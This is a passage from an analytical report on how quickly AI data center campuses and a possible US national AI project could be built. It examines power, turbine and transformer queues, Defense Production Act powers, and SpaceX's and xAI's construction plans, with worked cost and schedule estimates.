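The builders aimed to have power in every building by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that only half the campus was computing in late May, and in June it expected the other half to start in November. Some of the gap may be the time needed to install computers after the power is on. Repetition let Crusoe build four times as much as it first planned, but the last halls appear to have opened some months behind schedule.

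### Why companies hurry without an emergency

Governments paid for most of the speed in the earlier cases. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for it themselves. In August 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, estimated that customers who needed a large amount of computing soon would pay up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the data center industry. Opening a gigawatt one month early would then bring in about $4 billion:

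$50 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $4.2 billion

Microsoft reportedly gets roughly $14 billion a year for renting a gigawatt to OpenAI, or more than $1 billion a month. Epoch AI puts the total cost of a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, of which only $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. An owner can therefore spend heavily on overtime and expensive generators to open sooner and still come out ahead.

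xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 instead of waiting for a grid connection. It put them just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The plant grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, adding more than 700 megawatts in about five months. That is close to the pace of Egypt's emergency plant at Attaka, which reached 650 megawatts in six and a half months.

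Some of the burden falls on neighbors. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that after complaints about noise, Musk tried to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to house construction workers. Axios reported that Sightline Climate counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums on data centers in one month in early 2026.

### SpaceX's plan for 2027

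SpaceX wants to build about ten times as much in 2027 as Abilene has now. The company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and expected more than 2 by the end of the year, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. In August Musk called adding 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027 a conservative aim. He wanted to line up 20 gigawatts of projects and expected delays to reduce that to about 15.

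In October, Musk raised the target. He was "highly confident" of adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 to an existing 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. The 13 gigawatts in other reports is therefore probably the total at the end of 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) interprets it the same way in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. For comparison, all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power.

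SemiAnalysis considers the plan feasible. By early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts. Their main evidence is SpaceX's construction record. MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2 with 450 to 500 megawatts, took about five months from the start of vertical construction in March 2026, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the campus's IT power rose by about 470 megawatts between April and August. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the next building to take four months.

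The relation between build rate and lead time shows how much depends on those five months.

| Lead time per building | Build rate with 3.6 GW under construction | Construction needed for 10 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 8.6 GW a year | 4.2 GW |
| 12 months | 3.6 GW a year | 10 GW |

If SpaceX can repeat MiniHard's speed everywhere, most of the work it needs is already in progress. But MiniHard was built on an established campus with a power plant and crews nearby, and the five-month figure excludes the groundwork. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building 10 gigawatts in a year is a different task, because SpaceX must find land around the country with easy permits and access to gas.

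Electricity is a more immediate problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 8 gigawatts of power under Musk's control, which is less than the data center capacity they expect. They say SpaceX often finds the supply after construction has begun. At Portsmouth, by contrast, the utilities signed their power contract a month before groundbreaking. Yu (2026), in *SpaceX pushes AI scaling into industrial realm*, also identifies power equipment as the limiting factor.

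SpaceX would also need a lot of money. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at $225 billion or more in 2027. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the chipmaker Nvidia to lend some of the money and high rents to repay the rest in less than a year. However, SpaceX's customers Anthropic and Google can cancel on 90 days' notice, whereas the utilities at Portsmouth could borrow against a 25-year government contract.

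Outside forecasts are lower. In July, before SpaceX raised its target, Morgan Stanley projected about 8 gigawatts in 2028 and 16 by 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. Musk also tends to miss his target dates. In January 2026 he promised 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2 by April, but in August Epoch AI's estimate still worked out to only about 1.3. A similar delay of four months or more in 2027 would push much of the 10 gigawatts into 2028, though SpaceX could still add more in 2027 than any company has added in a year.

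## What a national AI project could and could not speed up

AI companies bid against one another for turbines, transformers and electricians. A government could override those bids by funding a national project and giving it first claim on whatever it needs. Since 2024 several people have urged or predicted such a project in the United States, usually with the Manhattan Project as the model. By late 2026 the federal government had offered land and used some emergency powers, but private companies were still paying for the campuses.

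### From an essay to the old weapons sites

In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built in record time. He also expected the government to start late, as it had with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

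In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The Energy Department has repeatedly made the same comparison, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

The department's main contribution so far has been land. In 2025 it listed 16 federal sites where companies might build data centers, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Several of them produced bomb material in the 1940s and 1950s.

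- **Oak Ridge.** In October 2025 the department asked for proposals for two pieces of land, one of them partly on the old K-25 site. By August 2026 it was turning the proposals down, at least for now, to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.
- **Portsmouth.** The department announced a data center and power project in March 2026.
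- **Savannah River.** In July 2026 it chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of generation on site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
- **Paducah.** Also in July, it announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with 2 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries.

The Paducah campus will draw as much power as the AEC ordered for Portsmouth in 1952, but the government's part in it is much smaller. Private investors are to pay its cost of more than $100 billion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected end of construction, more than five years after the department asked for offers in November 2025. In the 1950s, the Paducah plant was enriching uranium within 26 months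 after the AEC chose the site. The new campus is not on an emergency schedule, though its first data halls may open well before 2031.

Some of the industry's leaders have meanwhile asked for the government to have the power to slow frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported the call. In November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should be able to block risky training.

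### How large a project the money would buy

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how large a training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of two numbers. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

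Their first method starts from a budget.

1. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo program took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume that the government spends the higher amount for three years.
2. Hardware gets 80 percent of the money. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in the first year, and 30 percent more each year after that.
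3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their maximum speed. They use a less precise number format that doubles the speed.

$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the result would be half as large.

The second method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that the AI hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and that buyers would add about $230 billion a year on average. If the project took over most of this hardware, it would have computing power equal to 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They calculated that this many chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the results of the two methods and is roughly 10,000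 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the standard format. Under the first method's assumptions about running time, speed and number format, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the headline figure looks sounder than the higher one.

The two methods agree partly because an Apollo-sized budget is close to what companies were already expected to spend. The project would therefore gain much of its size by combining chips that would otherwise belong to competitors, which a merger could also do. Berg and Ho estimate that combining them would make the largest project four to five times as big and bring progress forward by about a year, even if nobody built anything faster.

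### Whether one site could get 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Real H100 servers draw about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so with 10 percent extra for cooling and other losses, 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts. To need only 7.4 gigawatts, the average chip would have to do about five times as much work per watt as an H100. At the 40 percent annual improvement that Berg and Ho assume, chips would take nearly five years to become that efficient, so a project that bought many of its chips in 2025 and 2026 might need more than 7.4 gigawatts.

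They assume a single site because that is the hardest case to power, and they give two ways to do it. The first would use new gas plants. Since 2021, companies had already made plans to install an extra 8.8 gigawatts of gas capacity in 2027, and the government could direct it to one place. The plants would cost about $8 billion, which is little compared with the chips, so the project could pay extra for speed.

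The second would enlarge a campus already under construction and take electricity from nearby power stations. They estimate that raising Abilene to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity. At Homer City, a planned campus in Pennsylvania, it would take about 6 percent of the state's capacity.

It would be hard to redirect new gas plants to the campus or supply it from existing power stations. By 2027, many of the gas plants due that year would already be half built elsewhere. The nearest large power station that Berg and Ho list for Abilene is 128 miles away by road, and the local network would need enough lines and transformers to bring in several gigawatts. According to Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, a transmission line in the United States usually takes about ten years to build. Berg and Ho also cite Egypt as a precedent, but its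 twelve generating blocks were spread across three sites and took 38 months from the contract, while only 30 months remained between July 2025 and the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho acknowledge several other weaknesses in their estimate. A war over Taiwan could prompt a national project but also cut off its supply of chips, many of which come from there. Buying so much hardware would raise its price. Very large training runs also need smaller experiments first, and money can't always shorten the time those take. Berg and Ho present the estimate as a study of what is possible, and do not recommend or predict a project.

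Private plans have since exceeded part of the estimate. SpaceX alone hopes to add 10 gigawatts in 2027, though across many sites, and its plan could cost at least as much as an Apollo-sized program. A single 7.4-gigawatt site would still be more than four times the size of any campus in November 2026. It would be useful mainly if training had to happen in one place, since companies can already get more total power by using many sites around the country. A national project that started in January 2027 would have 12 months to build the site by Berg and Ho's date, which is less time than Colossus 2 took to reach its first gigawatt.

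### The wait for turbines and transformers

Large gas turbines have the longest queue. GE Vernova, one of the main makers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 delivery, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The company's total orders, including other equipment, reached $197 billion in the third quarter, 96 percent more than a year earlier, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

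Estimates for large transformers vary more. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives an average wait of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, based on a survey from the second quarter of 2025. More recent accounts give longer waits. *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC, November 2026) reports that an order can take more than three years. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

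Transformer manufacturers can't expand quickly. About 80 percent of the large transformers that Americans buy are imported, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores, according to 赵 in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*. New factories in North America should start production around 2028.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the gap (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

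### What the government can order

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the closest modern equivalent of the wartime priority ratings. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the 1950 law's two main powers. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. Title III lets the government make loans, subsidize production and promise to buy a factory's output.

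A priority order could cut years from the wait for a transformer or turbine, because most of that time is spent in a queue. But the government would have to be the buyer or bring the campus into a defense program. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Title III works more slowly, because even if a promise to buy transformers persuades a company to build a factory, construction takes years.

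Recent energy projects have relied on Title III of the Defense Production Act. On 20 April 2026, President Trump issued five determinations that made energy supplies and grid equipment eligible for funding under the act, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid* (2026). They waived the usual requirements for purchases under the act. *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers transformers and other grid equipment, cites the national energy emergency Trump declared in January 2025.

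The sums are small compared with the cost of a data center. Congress had provided $1 billion, and an environmental lawyer told Utility Dive in April that about $323 million remained for the fiscal year. A gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion, including $35 billion for chips, according to figures from the engineering company Bechtel in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026).

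Much of the money went to fossil fuels. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Energy Department set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power stations and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal. It also offered $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million to upgrade power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The power line upgrade is the most relevant to data centers. It should take two years and add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, less than a third of what a gigawatt campus needs.

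The act also expires regularly. It lapsed in the fall of 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress then extended it only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Energy Department was still announcing purchases under it in October. A House bill would extend the act to 2031 but limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A company planning a three-year project can't be sure its priority will last.

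Emergency electricity orders can keep old power stations running or move power between utilities, which may help a campus that already has a connection. They don't build new lines, and they can also limit data centers' use of grid power. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that a federal order in October 2026 authorized a distributor to make large customers switch to backup power if necessary. In 1944, by contrast, the government ordered a utility to serve Hanford before anyone else. Orders like the 2026 one might still speed up some connections, because a utility needs less spare capacity for a customer it can disconnect in a shortage.

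Another emergency measure may make equipment scarcer. In August 2026, Trump declared an emergency and moved to keep some foreign-made equipment off the grid (Walton, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, 2026). The effect will depend on how the Energy Department applies the order, but the grid relies heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese (POWER Magazine, *Executive Order 14421*, 2026).

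Federal land can shorten the search for a site and help a developer avoid local opposition. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes avoiding that opposition as one of the administration's aims. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers. But projects on federal land can still need state approval, as at Paducah, where state regulators had to approve the power contract in July 2026. A federal lease can also add a step, because federal decisions on infrastructure normally require an environmental review, which Bye says can take years. Congress could waive the review for named sites, as Germany did for its LNG terminals.

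### A worked schedule for one campus

Suppose an owner decides in January 2027 to build a one-gigawatt campus. The site already has a gas pipeline, and the utility has spare power but must upgrade its lines. The campus can open once the buildings and chips are ready and either the grid connection or the on-site power station is working.

- **Permits and site: 12 months.** At Paducah, eight months passed between the request for offers and the announcement of the developers. The example allows four more for the remaining approvals.
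- **Buildings: 24 months after the permits.** Global Data Center Hub gives roughly two years for a data center building. The buildings are ready in month 36.
- **Grid connection: 42 months.** The transformers take 36 months to arrive and an assumed 6 to install and test. Meanwhile, the utility gets its permits in 12 months and upgrades its lines in 24, the time planned for the federally supported project in Virginia and West Virginia.
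- **On-site turbines: 54 months.** The first delivery slots are in January 2031, 48 months away, and installation takes another 6.
- **Chips: 12 months.** This is an assumption, but the chips could take three times as long without delaying the campus.

The campus opens in month 42, when the grid connection is ready. Bechtel similarly describes waits of "multiple years" for the grid.

In an emergency, the government could waive most permits, which would cut the first step to 2 months. Crews at Wilhelmshaven drove their first pile 67 days after the chancellor's announcement. The government could also have crews work around the clock, which might finish the buildings in 12 months, since each hall at Abilene takes about 10. Finally, it could put the project first in the equipment queues, which would cut the wait for transformers to perhaps 12 months. The turbines would then be running in 19 months,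 as in Egypt, where Siemens had spare factory capacity.

| Emergency measure | Buildings ready | First power source ready | Campus opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 36 | Month 42 (grid) | Month 42 |
| Permits waived | Month 26 | Month 42 (grid) | Month 42 |
| Round-the-clock shifts | Month 24 | Month 42 (grid) | Month 42 |
| First place in queues | Month 36 | Month 19 (turbines) | Month 36 |
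| All three | Month 14 | Month 19 (turbines) | Month 19 |

Waiving permits or adding shifts saves no time on its own, because the campus still has to wait for its transformers. Moving to the front of the queues saves only 6 months, because the buildings then become the critical path. Together, the measures save 23 months. The turbines then determine the shortest possible schedule, because the line upgrade would delay the grid connection until month 26 even with the permits waived.

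Nineteen months from the decision would be very fast for an ordinary owner, but xAI built Colossus 2 without emergency powers in 14 to 18 months from the start of construction. It avoided the queue for large turbines by using many smaller ones, and added more than 700 megawatts in about five months. At that pace, the owner in the example could install 1.2 gigawatts, including some reserve, in about nine months. Construction of the buildings would then limit the schedule, and the campus could open in month 14. Priority orders would do little to shorten this schedule unless the smaller turbines or the chips ran short.

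### Ten campuses at once

Ten campuses would need about 12 gigawatts of turbines. If GE Vernova clears its 116-gigawatt backlog by the end of 2030, it will deliver about 2.2 gigawatts a month. The government could take all of that output for five and a half months, but every other customer would wait that much longer.

Moving the ten campuses from the back of the queue to the front would bring their turbines forward by 53 months. The gain to them exactly matches the loss to everyone else, apart from rounding:

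Gain: 12 gigawatts × 53 months ≈ 640 gigawatt-months

Loss: 116 gigawatts × 5.5 months ≈ 640 gigawatt-months

A government might still consider this worthwhile if it thinks the ten campuses matter more than the power stations it delays. But some of those stations would supply other data centers, so delaying them would offset part of the gain in AI computing.

If the government took only a quarter of GE Vernova's output, to protect other customers, it would get enough turbines for another campus about every 2.2 months. The first campus would still get power in month 19, but the tenth would wait until month 39, only three months sooner than without emergency measures. Ordering from other turbine makers would help, but their customers would then have to wait. The wartime priority ratings had the same weakness once most orders carried a high rating.

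Labor would run short too. Bermudez reports Bechtel's estimate that a gigawatt campus may need more than 5,000 skilled workers at the peak of construction. Halving the construction time would roughly double that to 10,000, still less than half the number at Portsmouth. Ten such campuses built at once would need about 100,000.

Suppose the government can find only 50,000 workers. It could build all ten campuses at the ordinary pace and finish the buildings in month 26. Or it could put everyone on five campuses, finish those in month 14, and then build the other five by month 26. The second plan is better, since half the buildings are ready a year earlier and the rest are no later. It works only if doubling the workforce halves the time and the first five campuses have power.

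Chips might also become a bottleneck. Based on Bechtel's figure, ten gigawatts of capacity would need about $350 billion worth of chips, and any the government diverted from existing orders would leave other campuses short.

### How much further an emergency could cut the time

The best argument for large time savings is that most of the delay comes from queues and rules. Buyers wait much longer for a large transformer than it takes to make one. 赵 puts the normal delivery time before the pandemic at 12 to 16 weeks, though that seems short for the largest units, which manufacturers build to order. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher who spoke to Bye, considers permits the main reason the United States doesn't build power stations much faster. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, a research institute, told her that executive and legislative action together could speed up the process dramatically.

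A government could also take electricity from existing customers, which requires no new turbines. Portsmouth ran on borrowed power for its first five months. Berg and Ho would redirect 2 percent of Texas's capacity to Abilene, which is small enough that other stations might replace most of it.

This argument is convincing for one campus, or perhaps a few, but moving buyers up a queue doesn't make the factories produce more. Borrowed power is also limited; Portsmouth could borrow less than half a gigawatt.

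Skeptics can point out that companies already earn enough from opening early to pay for overtime, small turbines and early orders. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The federal government has achieved less so far, with one site set aside, another due in 2031, and much of its emergency energy money going to coal.

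But these are poor examples of what a national project could do, because the government has not funded a gigawatt campus or given one first claim on equipment. In the Second World War, the government needed several attempts to find workable controls. A new priority system might eventually work just as well, but the example above assumes that it works from the first month.

Over several years, a government could do more by enlarging the factories. Manufacturers may be reluctant to expand without a guarantee after canceled orders ended the last American gas boom. A long federal purchase commitment could provide that guarantee, much as the AEC's 25-year contract persuaded utilities to build power plants for Portsmouth.

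A crisis with China could give the president the political support to start a national project, but it could also slow construction because data centers depend on imported chips and transformers. Most American war plants of the 1940s, by contrast, used American steel and machinery. According to Tuddenham, the Johns Hopkins researchers estimate that a trade disruption would raise the shortfall in transformers to 25 percent.
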